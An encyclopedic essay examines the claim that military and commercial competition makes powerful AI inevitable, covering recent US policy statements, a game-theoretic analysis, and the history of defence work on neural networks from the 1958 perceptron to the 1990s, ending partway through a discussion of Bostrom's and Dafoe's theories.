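# Military adoption of AI and the claim that competition makes powerful AI inevitable

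## The claim that competition makes powerful AI inevitable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort images, steer drones, plan supplies and propose targets. Much of the AI they now want consists of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which private companies build for the general public. As these models have improved, some scientists, executives and politicians have called for a slower pace or a pause. A common reply is that nobody can stop, because if one country or company declines to build powerful AI, or to arm itself with it, another will, and the one that declined will be weaker. The inevitability claim is that competition ensures some state or firm will build and use powerful AI, whatever others decide.

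The United States Navy funded an early learning machine, the perceptron, in 1958, and sceptics say armed forces have adopted its descendants gradually since then, with modest effect. Some people who want faster adoption agree that it has been gradual so far. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically under-deployed AI.

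### The claim in current policy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (chips, models and applications) will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race. The White House also urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, which it considers necessary for keeping their global preeminence.

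In a 9 January strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "therefore speed wins". He wanted suppliers to deliver their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and he ordered a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend.

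US leaders cited competition with China when they responded to the idea of a pause in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A day later, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause on 14 September, he neither endorsed one nor dismissed the risks, but he said that the United States had to stay ahead in a long-term race with China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*). The next day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs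 no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

Politicians and companies had already made similar arguments. Vance had discussed AI in Rome in May 2025 for Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes his worry that Americans who paused might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China. It also cites similar language from two senators, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Chuck Schumer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

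In these remarks the speakers stop short of calling powerful AI inevitable. What they claim is that stopping, or slowing, would cost the country its lead. It is a short step from there to the larger claim, and Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, an essay critical of the race, puts the resulting logic in one line: "AGI is inevitable, so the United States should be first." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every area of intelligence.)

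### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Powerful AI gives those who have it a large advantage over those who do not.
2. Several states or firms could build it.
3. None of them can trust the others to stop.
4. So at least one of them builds it.
5. Armed forces then use it in war.

A state may distrust its rivals and still decline to build powerful AI because it costs too much, frightens the state's own voters, or might escape the state's control. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that going without powerful AI is worse than all of these. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment comes very close to stating this premise. But the sentence compares the sizes of two risks, and he estimated neither in the unclassified text of the Department of War memorandum.

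Many people who find the premise obvious accept it as a general theory of history, called military-economic adaptationism, in which states and firms that forgo an advantageous technology lose ground to those that adopt it. Cases where governments went without a technology for a long time, despite thinking it feasible and useful, are evidence against the theory, while cases where they gave up their restraint once a rival went ahead are evidence for it. Neither kind of evidence would settle the case of AI, which may be more useful or more dangerous than any earlier technology.

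### What the rivals are building

Nearly all of today's powerful AI consists of neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and using a large stock of examples, such as photographs with the correct labels. The network outputs a label, and a formula measures the error. A procedure then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After enough repetitions, the network can label photographs that were not among its examples.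 Language models are first trained in the same way, with the next fragment of a text as the correct answer.

This method is why alignment is hard. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring formula, but the network ends up with whatever rule happened to score well. Harvard International Review gives the example of an AI trained to pick strawberries that has instead learned to pick the nearest red object, so it also picks red peppers. The White House concedes that such unpredictability can make advanced AI difficult to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

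A dual-use technology, such as the jet engine, has both civilian and military uses. AI is an extreme case because the same model can be both the civilian and the military product. A network that finds tumours in scans differs from one that finds tanks in satellite pictures mainly in its training examples, and a general-purpose language model can summarise intelligence reports without retraining. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes sense only for a technology of this kind. Dual use supports the inevitability claim because, even if a government renounced AI weapons, its companies would still build the underlying models for ordinary customers, and rival governments could not easily tell whether those models also had military uses.

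Software also spreads fast. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Test scores are only a rough guide to military worth, but this is good evidence that more than one country could build powerful AI. It also counts against the premise about advantage. If a rival can copy an achievement within months, the advantage must be very large or very quick to exploit to matter. Arbel and Tokson give two examples of long leads, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips, but these rest on industrial capacity and manufacturing knowledge that few possess.

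A defender of the claim has two replies. The first is that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI could speed up its own improvement or disarm an enemy all at once. That would need evidence that short leads in AI turn into lasting ones. The second, which seems more plausible, is that the danger is having no powerful AI at all, rather than coming second. But this is a reason to keep roughly level with rivals, a more modest aim than the dominance the White House wants.

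### Why rivals might not stop

The premise about trust is based on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Two states deciding whether to build powerful AI might be in the same position. In this table, higher numbers are better, and State A's result comes first.

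| | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds off, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding off. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding off. A therefore builds. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, when they could have had 3 each by both holding off.

A would build even if it were certain that B had stopped, because building alone has the highest payoff, so trust makes no difference here. Mistrust matters only where each state would prefer joint restraint to building alone, perhaps because whoever builds might lose control of the result. If the 4s were below 3, for example, a state that was sure of the other's restraint would do best to hold off as well. Inspection could be enough where mistrust is the obstacle, but a true prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties, or future dealings that the parties would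 be sorry to lose. People who say that nobody can trust China to stop, or nobody can trust America, rarely say which situation they mean.

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, so both arm and neither is safer. Mistrust can cause this even if neither state wants the upper hand. Harvard International Review describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles and expanded their own programme to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been leading. The episode supports the inevitability claim because fear did produce weapons, but it also weakens the claim because the fear was mistaken and better information might have calmed it. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of an AI race altogether, think that talk of one creates an unnecessary security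 dilemma. There was a small sign of this in September 2026, when Qi, writing in China's *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who saw both American positions, slowing down and refusing to stop, as ways of containing China.

Secret breaches of past agreements, or a demonstration that nobody can check what a data centre is doing, would support the claim that rivals cannot trust one another to stop. Pauses that one side announced, the other verified and both kept would be evidence against it.

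### From invention to use

Invention is getting something to work for the first time, while adoption is putting it into regular use, which can come decades later or never. An army that has bought a targeting program adopts it only after units have trained with it, commanders have come to rely on it, and staff work has been reorganised around it.

The officials who press hardest for speed know that building AI does not automatically lead to fielding it. According to the White House plan, the bottleneck is slow and limited adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, more than any shortage of models. Hegseth wrote that an "AI-first" force would have to redesign its procedures as if current AI had existed when they were first written. He also named seven lead projects, demanded monthly progress reports, and warned that funding would be reviewed for exercises that made no meaningful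 use of AI. He would hardly have needed to give such orders if adoption were automatic.

The builder and the user are also usually different organisations, and the builder may object to military use. Hegseth instructed his officials to write "any lawful use" into the Department of War's AI contracts, because a supplier's usage policy might otherwise rule out some military applications. The last step of the argument therefore needs separate evidence. Contracts, pilot projects and press releases are weak evidence. Much stronger evidence would be units that fight differently because of AI and continue to do so after the trial ends. If armed forces could have a powerful model but didn't use it, or used it only for paperwork, that would count against this step.

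### Versions of the claim

"Powerful AI is inevitable" can mean that some actor will have it or that every major actor will, either soon or eventually. The claim can also refer to building it, deploying it with armed forces, or using it in combat. The weakest version is that someone will eventually build powerful AI, and the strongest is that every major power will soon use it in combat. Evidence for the weakest version gives little support to the strongest, yet speakers often defend a weak version and draw conclusions from a strong one.

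The meaning of "powerful" also shifts. If today's frontier models qualify, American and Chinese firms have already built powerful AI, and only its use is in question. If the word means superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, people also dispute whether it will be built.

The claim could mean that some actor will build powerful AI or that every actor must, and the difference matters to a state that is considering abstaining. Even if somebody is certain to build it, that state might instead buy the technology later, rely on an ally for protection, or spend the money on defences. The United States and China also help create the competition they describe. If each builds only because it expects the other to, the outcome depends on decisions that both could change, so "inevitable" is too strong a word.

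A pause is about timing, so someone who asks for one can accept that powerful AI will come eventually. Amodei, for example, was asking for time. To defeat that request, an opponent has to show that a rival would use the pause to catch up or pull ahead, and that the lost ground would matter more than the safety work done in the meantime. Trump, Vance and Johnson need this version of the claim. The relevant evidence is how many months behind the rival is, how fast it is gaining, and how much a lead of that length is worth to an army.

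## 1958 to 2000: neural networks in defence before deep learning

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise what it sees. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, sponsored the work. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center also sponsored it, according to the catalogue entry for SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington, where Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 computer. The New York Times headline the next day began "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026).

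Rosenblatt's claims went well beyond the demonstration. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to Popular Science's *From the archives*, he also said it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. The machine his team then built, the Mark I, could tell squares from circles. It had a grid of 400 light sensors, and small electric motors turned the adjustable resistors that held its weights.

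### Trials on aerial photographs

The Navy also considered a more modest use for perceptrons, searching reconnaissance photographs. There were more photographs than trained people could examine, and a machine that searched the routine ones for a single kind of object would have saved them a great deal of time. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported the first experiments, which the Office of Naval Research funded. Project Maven took on a similar task for drone video in 2017.

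Murray first trained the Mark I to recognise the letter X. In the test it responded to every X, but also to 59 per cent of the other letters. When he used simple shapes instead of letters, false alarms fell to 17 per cent. He then showed the machine each pattern in four positions and trained it on a few examples of what to ignore. In a small test, these changes removed all the false alarms for X.

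Murray could not use real photographs, because the Mark I's sensors registered only black or white, and 400 of them were too few to show more than blotches. He instead traced ships and aircraft from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines, and projected the silhouettes, always upright, over lines or dots representing background clutter. Half of the Mark I, working as a separate machine, found the ship in 20 of 24 cluttered views and raised three false alarms in 24 views of clutter alone. In another test, the Mark I had to respond to an aircraft inside a revetment, a protective bank of earth, and ignore empty revetments, aircraft in the open and other airfield structures. It found the aircraft 11 times out of 12, with two false alarms in 36 views.

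These are respectable scores for 1961, but they would have left an analyst with a lot of work. Suppose 10,000 views contain ten ships. At Murray's rates, the machine would find eight of the ships and raise about 1,200 false alarms. The analyst would have far fewer pictures to look at, but would never see the other two ships.

Performance also fell when conditions changed. Murray trained the machine on the regular dot pattern of a fuel depot's storage tanks, and it recognised the pattern every time at the original size. When he shrank the image to 60 per cent of that size, the machine recognised it 40 per cent of the time. When he laid dense lines over the original, the machine recognised it 20 per cent of the time.

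### The learning rule and exclusive-or

In the Mark I, fixed random connections carried signals from the sensors to a layer of intermediate units, and training adjusted only the weights between those units and the output. Call the signals that reach the output *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each of them 1 or 0. The output unit computes

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where *b* is an adjustable constant that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. The output *y* is 1 ("ship") if *s* is above zero and 0 ("no ship") otherwise. A trainer supplies the right answer, *t*. In its standard form, the rule then changes each weight as follows, with *η* again the step size:

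*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *η*(*t* − *y*)*x*ᵢ

The constant *b* changes by *η*(*t* − *y*). When the answer was right, *t* − *y* is zero and everything stays as it was.

Suppose a picture that contains a ship produces the three signals (1, 0, 1). If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, and *b* = 0, then *s* = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the machine wrongly outputs "no ship". With *η* = 0.3, the rule adds 0.3 to the first and third weights and to *b*. The second weight stays at 0.5 because its signal was 0 and didn't affect *s*. For the same picture, *s* is now 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the machine correctly outputs "ship". Later pictures may undo some of the correction, but mathematicians proved that if any set of weights sorts all the training examples correctly, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of mistakes.

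Sometimes no such set exists. The simplest case is exclusive-or, where the unit should switch on only when exactly one of two signals is on. To compute this, a single layer would have to satisfy four conditions.

- With both signals off, *b* ≤ 0.
- With only the first on, *w*₁ + *b* > 0.
- With only the second on, *w*₂ + *b* > 0.
- With both on, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*. Since *b* is zero or negative, −*b* is zero or positive, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. Murray's aircraft test avoided this problem because "aircraft and revetment" is an "and", which can be computed with both weights set to 1 and *b* = −1.5.

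A second trainable layer removes the obstacle. One hidden unit can switch on if at least one signal is on, and another only if both are. Subtracting the second from the first gives an output that is on only when exactly one signal is on. But the perceptron rule cannot train the hidden units, because it needs the correct output for each unit and the trainer knows only the correct final output. Back-propagation, which became popular in 1986 and still trains today's networks, replaced the on–off switch with a smooth curve, so that calculus could be used to adjust the hidden weights too.

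### The turn to symbolic AI

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, largely abandoned neural networks in favour of symbolic AI, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) later reported. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and a program reasons from them. An expert system, for example, applies rules that engineers have drawn from interviews with a specialist.

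The book cannot be the whole explanation, because military money was already running out six years earlier. In March 1963 a planning staff in American photographic intelligence attended briefings on the perceptron and a rival learning machine, Conflex I. The CIA's resulting memorandum, *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), called the perceptron research thorough but "likely to be slow in yielding directly applicable techniques or hardware". It added that one of the two projects would end in June because the Navy could no longer pay for it. Censors blacked out the project's name, but the Air Force was supporting Conflex, so the Navy's project was almost certainly the perceptron.

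A technical paper filed with the memorandum explains why progress was slow. Existing machines could classify a clean silhouette, and this task, handled by the perceptron, had become the last and easiest stage of the system. The difficulty was segmentation, finding where an object begins and ends in a photograph full of shadows, roads and other objects. The engineers tried a simple filter. For each point in the picture, they computed the average brightness of a square frame around it and marked the point as part of an object if it differed from that average by about two standard deviations. A frame 16 points wide reproduced a group of buildings well but missed a seaplane ramp. A 32-point frame picked up the ramp but made the buildings run together.

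Historians have reconstructed this episode from declassified papers. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) looked for the origins of the intelligence agencies' research on recognising features in satellite pictures. In *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, Irwin (2024) argues that automatic target recognition, software that picks out and classifies military objects in sensor data, grew out of an American urge to speed up military action.

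In 1964, a year after the Navy's funding for the perceptron ran out, the CIA was concerned about Soviet advances in artificial intelligence, including pattern recognition and machine learning, according to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). This concern did not restore the perceptron's funding. Interest in automatic target recognition lasted longer than faith in neural networks. *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, by Milgram and Rosenfeld, describes research on finding tanks and trucks in heat images, which DARPA and the Army's Night Vision Laboratory funded under a 1976 contract. The programs looked for regions whose brightness and edges agreed and did not use a trained network.

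### Strategic Computing

Symbolic AI also had a large military programme. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA spent about a billion dollars over ten years, much of it on chips, parallel computers, and research on vision, speech and expert systems. To move this research towards practical use, DARPA chose an application for each of the main military services.

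The Army's demonstration was an autonomous land vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck carrying a video camera, a laser scanner and racks of computers. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road near Denver at roughly walking pace, and by 1987 it was reaching about 20 kilometres an hour. It detected the road mainly by colour and brightness, so shadows or changes in the light could cause errors. No army could have used it in combat, and DARPA wound the demonstrations down at the end of the 1980s.

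Contractors built the Air Force a pilot's aide, a group of expert systems to monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest tactics. It ran in flight simulators, but the Air Force never put it into service. The Navy came closest to a working product. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system tracked the readiness of ships and proposed substitutes when one dropped out of a planned operation, which cut the work from hours to minutes. The task was easier because ships' readiness reports were already in a database, so the program didn't have to interpret images or speech.

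Strategic Computing wound down for several reasons. The programmes for vision, planning and speech were hard to combine into a single system. Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, doubted that AI was ready and cut its budget in the late 1980s. Congress was limiting spending, the Cold War was ending, and the parallel computers looked like a better investment than the software they were supposed to run. By 1993 what remained of the initiative had become part of a general programme for high-performance computing. Japan's project had ended the year before without the breakthrough Washington had feared. Fear of a rival had led the United States to fund Strategic Computing, as the inevitability claim would predict, but the initiative did not produce the machines it was meant to build.

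One of the better road-following systems of the period was a neural network. At Carnegie Mellon University, with DARPA support, Dean Pomerleau trained a small network to turn a coarse video image of the road into a steering direction. Later versions learned from a few minutes of human driving and then steered a van on motorways. But a network trained on one kind of road did badly on another, so Pomerleau had to train a separate network for each type.

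### A logistics planner in the Gulf War

The best-known military success of AI in these years did not use a neural network. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners had to work out which units, vehicles and supplies would travel on which ships and aircraft, from which ports, and in what order. A change to one entry could disrupt thousands of others. Within months, DARPA's contractors worked with the planners to build the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which let the planners edit a deployment plan on screen, simulate it against the available transport, and see where cargo would arrive late. It could handle up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo. Staff used it to plan the movement of forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

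DARPA officials later said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. They were judging their own agency's work, and a good part of DART's value came from an ordinary database and a clear display. Still, the planners adopted it quickly. They had an urgent problem, the data were already machine-readable, and the tool fitted their job. They adopted it to meet a deadline in the Gulf, and no rival's AI played any part in the decision.

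### The DARPA Neural Network Study

By 1987 neural networks were back in fashion. Back-propagation had given researchers the training method they lacked, cheap computers let them try it, and about 2,000 people came to a conference in San Diego that summer. DARPA asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess the field, and panels of specialists heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how they knew, and how well other methods did the same job, and they kept returning to these questions.

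The panels reviewed 77 applications, more of them in vision than in any other area, and examined 11 closely. Four of the 77 had been deployed, all of them civilian.

- A program from the company Nestor assessed the risk that borrowers would default, and matched the best human loan officers at spotting bad risks.
- A single-layer network, which the telephone and electronics company GTE was still installing, monitored a production line for fluorescent light bulbs.
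- Intel sold a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words.
- An adaptive channel equaliser, a single artificial neuron, cleaned up voice signals in nearly all long-distance telephone systems.

The equaliser, the simplest possible neural network, had become part of the telephone network, so neural networks did not disappear after 1969. But the military applications among the 11, such as target tracking, target recognition and sonar classification, had not got beyond simulations or demonstrations. Many of the panellists were leading advocates of neural networks, so they had good reason to count generously.

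MIT Lincoln Laboratory blamed a lack of funding and slow hardware. It compared the speed of computers and animals in connections per second. Each connection takes one multiplication and one addition.

| System | Connections per second |
|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 25,000 |
| VAX minicomputer | 100,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50,000,000 |
| Fly | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Human brain | about 10,000,000,000,000,000 |

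Typical simulators managed about 10⁷ connections a second, a hundredth of the rate of a fly's nervous system. In one demonstration, a network with 17 million connections, running on a VAX, filled in the outline of a tank partly hidden from a laser radar by trees. At 100,000 connections a second, one pass through that network takes nearly three minutes. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost two kilometres in that time.

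The panels nevertheless came out in favour of neural networks, because demonstrations had worked on a variety of problems. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who had commissioned the study, predicted in his foreword that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. DARPA expected electronic networks to approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years. Craig Fields, its deputy director of research, told Popular Science that "bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons." DARPA expected networks of that complexity to be enough for battlefield surveillance and detecting stealth aircraft.

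Popular Science reported that the study recommended $400 million over eight years. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in November 1988 the Pentagon announced $33 million over 17 months and said it would look at the results before deciding on more. That is about $23 million a year, compared with the recommended average of $50 million, and about a twelfth of the recommended total. The agency had just been disappointed by expert systems and was cautious about neural networks.

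The trial was sensibly designed. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described a programme of seed grants for sonar signals, continuous speech and automatic target recognition. Researchers would compare the speed, accuracy and cost of neural networks with those of Bayesian classifiers, which use statistics to choose the most probable category for a set of measurements. The programme thus funded research into Feynman's last question. DARPA continued to fund neural networks into the 1990s, but no programme of the recommended size followed.

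### Sonar, radar and flight control

Sonar looked like the most promising military use. Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, had helped develop a network that distinguished the sonar echoes of a rock from those of a metal cylinder standing in for a mine. It had 60 inputs, each giving the echo's strength in one frequency band, and up to 24 hidden units. After about 30,000 training trials on 104 echoes, it classified 90 per cent of another 104 correctly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory considered this comparable to the performance of trained people and conventional classifiers.

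With only 104 test echoes, chance alone could move the score by about six percentage points either way. More seriously, the test echoes came from the same cylinder and the same rock as the training echoes. The experiment therefore showed that the network could recognise these two objects from new echoes, but not how well it would do with other mines, rocks or seabeds, which a navy clearing a harbour needs to know.

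Target recognition from radar and infrared images had the same weakness. In *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition*, a 1990 review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of the Navy's research, Roth wrote that existing systems raised too many false alarms and needed substantial development before operational use. A tank looks different when the light or viewing angle changes, and another vehicle or a bush may hide part of it. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss small and faint targets. In simulations, a network that searched for many variants of a feature at once improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 12 decibels, a factor of about 16. Roth thought that learning from examples would also spare engineers the enormous labour of writing rules for every target and setting.

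Tests later in the decade confirmed his worry about variation. DARPA and the Air Force collected thousands of radar images of military vehicles and released many of them to researchers. Several kinds of classifier, including neural networks, scored above 90 per cent when the radar's downward angle was almost the same in training and testing. Scores dropped sharply when the angle changed a lot, and also fell when the test vehicle was a different version of the same model or carried different equipment. In war the enemy decides what its vehicles look like, so high scores on familiar images were a poor guide to performance in the field.

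Flight control suited neural networks better, because the control system can compare how the aircraft should have responded to a command with how it did respond, and a network can use the difference to adjust its weights in flight. In December 1998 Boeing and the Air Force flew the X-36, a small tailless research aircraft without a pilot on board, with a network meant to compensate for damaged or jammed control surfaces. The next year NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a network that engineers had trained beforehand. Both were research flights. Before an air force would rely on a controller that changes itself in flight, somebody had to show that it would never make a fatal error, and nobody had a good way to show that.

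Intelligence agencies may have gone further in secret. Fortune (2026) describes a network that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had trained to find missile launchers in pictures of Russian forests. In an example of dual use, researchers later ran digitised mammograms through it to look for breast cancer, using some 200,000 images from a Boston hospital. Fortune does not report how much analysts relied on the network to find launchers.

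In the open record up to 2000, neural networks in defence were mostly experimental. Armed forces did use automatic image matching, but without neural networks. In the 1991 Gulf War, Tomahawk cruise missiles corrected their course by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with stored pictures of the ground. This method needed no training because planners knew in advance what the camera should show.

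### Did a network learn the weather?

A famous story about military neural networks describes this kind of failure under new conditions. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It classifies every photograph correctly, including those the researchers had held back from training. When the Pentagon tries new photographs, the network does no better than chance. Someone then notices that all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the original photographs of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

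The story of a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned some irrelevant difference between the photographs is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ in almost every detail. Their dates range from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. The pictures contrast tanks with empty woods, American tanks with Russian ones, or real tanks with plywood copies. The network supposedly relied on the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. No version can be traced to a report, a named project or a person who was there when the failure came to light. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published an influential version in 1992 and introduced it as a legend.

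A real project was the source of the story, or at least resembled it. In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at the electronics company Philco-Ford built a layered network with statistically estimated weights to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, after which the promised money went to a rival optical method. At about that time the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. In an email that *Machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces, he recalled standing up to suggest that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this.

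Fredkin was likely listening to Kanal's group, though this is unproven, and if so he was probably wrong. Their method first replaced each point's brightness with its difference from the points around it, which cancels the overall brightness of a picture. The final reports were secret, which leaves some room for doubt and helps to explain why nobody corrected the rumour. The danger is real, however. One later image classifier, which was not a neural network, recognised horses partly by the copyright watermark on their photographs. Another, trained to find cars in one collection of pictures, dropped from 57 to 36 per cent accuracy on a different collection. Such partial losses are more typical than the total collapse in the legend, and harder to notice.

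### A stall without a ban

The military wanted machines that recognise things throughout these four decades. The Navy and the Air Force funded the perceptron, the Army funded Kanal's tank finder, and DARPA funded infrared detection in the 1970s and neural networks in 1988. The sponsors kept pursuing the goal even when they gave up on particular methods, and they returned to neural networks once there was a better training method. Someone who believes the inevitability claim can cite this persistence as evidence.

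Neural networks, a dual-use technology that later proved very powerful, received little military support for nearly two decades in the middle of the Cold War. No treaty or law required this, and no protest movement had demanded it. The CIA was also monitoring Soviet work on neural networks. If competition reliably pushed states towards every technology that would one day be valuable, we would expect DARPA to have kept a serious programme going through the 1970s, if only as insurance.

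The objection that neural networks did not work yet, and so offered nothing to gain, is largely right for vision, as the three-minute tank shows, but less convincing for smaller problems. Training a version of the sonar network with 12 hidden units took about 30,000 passes through 744 connections, or roughly 70 million multiplications and additions including the backward corrections. The IBM 704 on which Rosenblatt gave his 1958 demonstration could do about 3,000 of these a second, so it could have finished in less than a day. Researchers lacked the training method, but the mathematics behind it was available by the early 1970s. With more money, they might well have found the method sooner.

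DARPA thought that neural networks were a dead end, so the stall was not an act of restraint, which would require a decision to forgo something that looked feasible and useful. In most of the cases that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas later collected, by contrast, states gave up technologies they believed in. The stall is evidence about foresight, because competing governments pursue technologies their advisers think will be worthwhile, and the advisers can be wrong for a generation.

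The stall also did the United States little harm, as far as anyone can tell, because no rival pulled ahead with neural networks in the meantime. It therefore does not show what happens to a state that abstains alone. The processors that ended the stall by making large networks practical after 2010 came from companies selling graphics cards for video games, not from a military programme.

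## 2000 to 2022: whether states and firms give up technologies that would pay

The United States neglected neural networks because its experts misjudged them. A harder test for the inevitability claim is a technology that a government or company believed in, could have had, and turned down. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for such decisions in his April 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) would let small groups make things that copy themselves and spread out of control. He did not trust defences, because any strong enough to stop such things might be dangerous too. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic option, and defined it as "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" (quoted in Matthijs Maas's survey *Paths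 Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022).

Joy's main precedent was the 1969 American decision to give up biological weapons. He conceded that giving up commercial technologies would be harder to verify. But he assumed that people can choose which technologies to develop, and two later theories suggest that they have less choice than he hoped.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more sweeping of the two claims, which he calls the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all the "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow. A capability is something the technology lets people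 do, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and more than one machine might provide it.

The reasoning is that neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds a line of research, instruments and general understanding still improve, until even a tiny effort there succeeds or somebody gets the same capability by another route. Neural networks, which video-game hardware helped to revive, are a good example.

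Bostrom explains how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even though research in general continued, which is what Joy wanted. Someone could also accept the conjecture and still think that research will one day stop.

This argument does not depend on competition and would apply equally to a world with a single government. The conjecture also gives no date, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. At most, it supports the weakest version of the inevitability claim, that somebody will eventually be able to build powerful AI. It is of very little help to a government deciding whether to pause for five years.

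### Dafoe's theory of selection

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, put competition at the centre of his 2015 theory of military-economic adaptationism. He wanted to reconcile scholars who study a single invention closely, such as the early bicycle, with those who study whole civilisations over centuries. The first group finds people arguing, changing their minds and making choices, while the second finds trends that nobody seems to have chosen, towards more energy, taller buildings and faster transport. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon while colleagues study the ripples made by wind and thrown stones. In this analogy, the colleagues would be wrong to dismiss the tidal pattern just because nobody could yet explain it.

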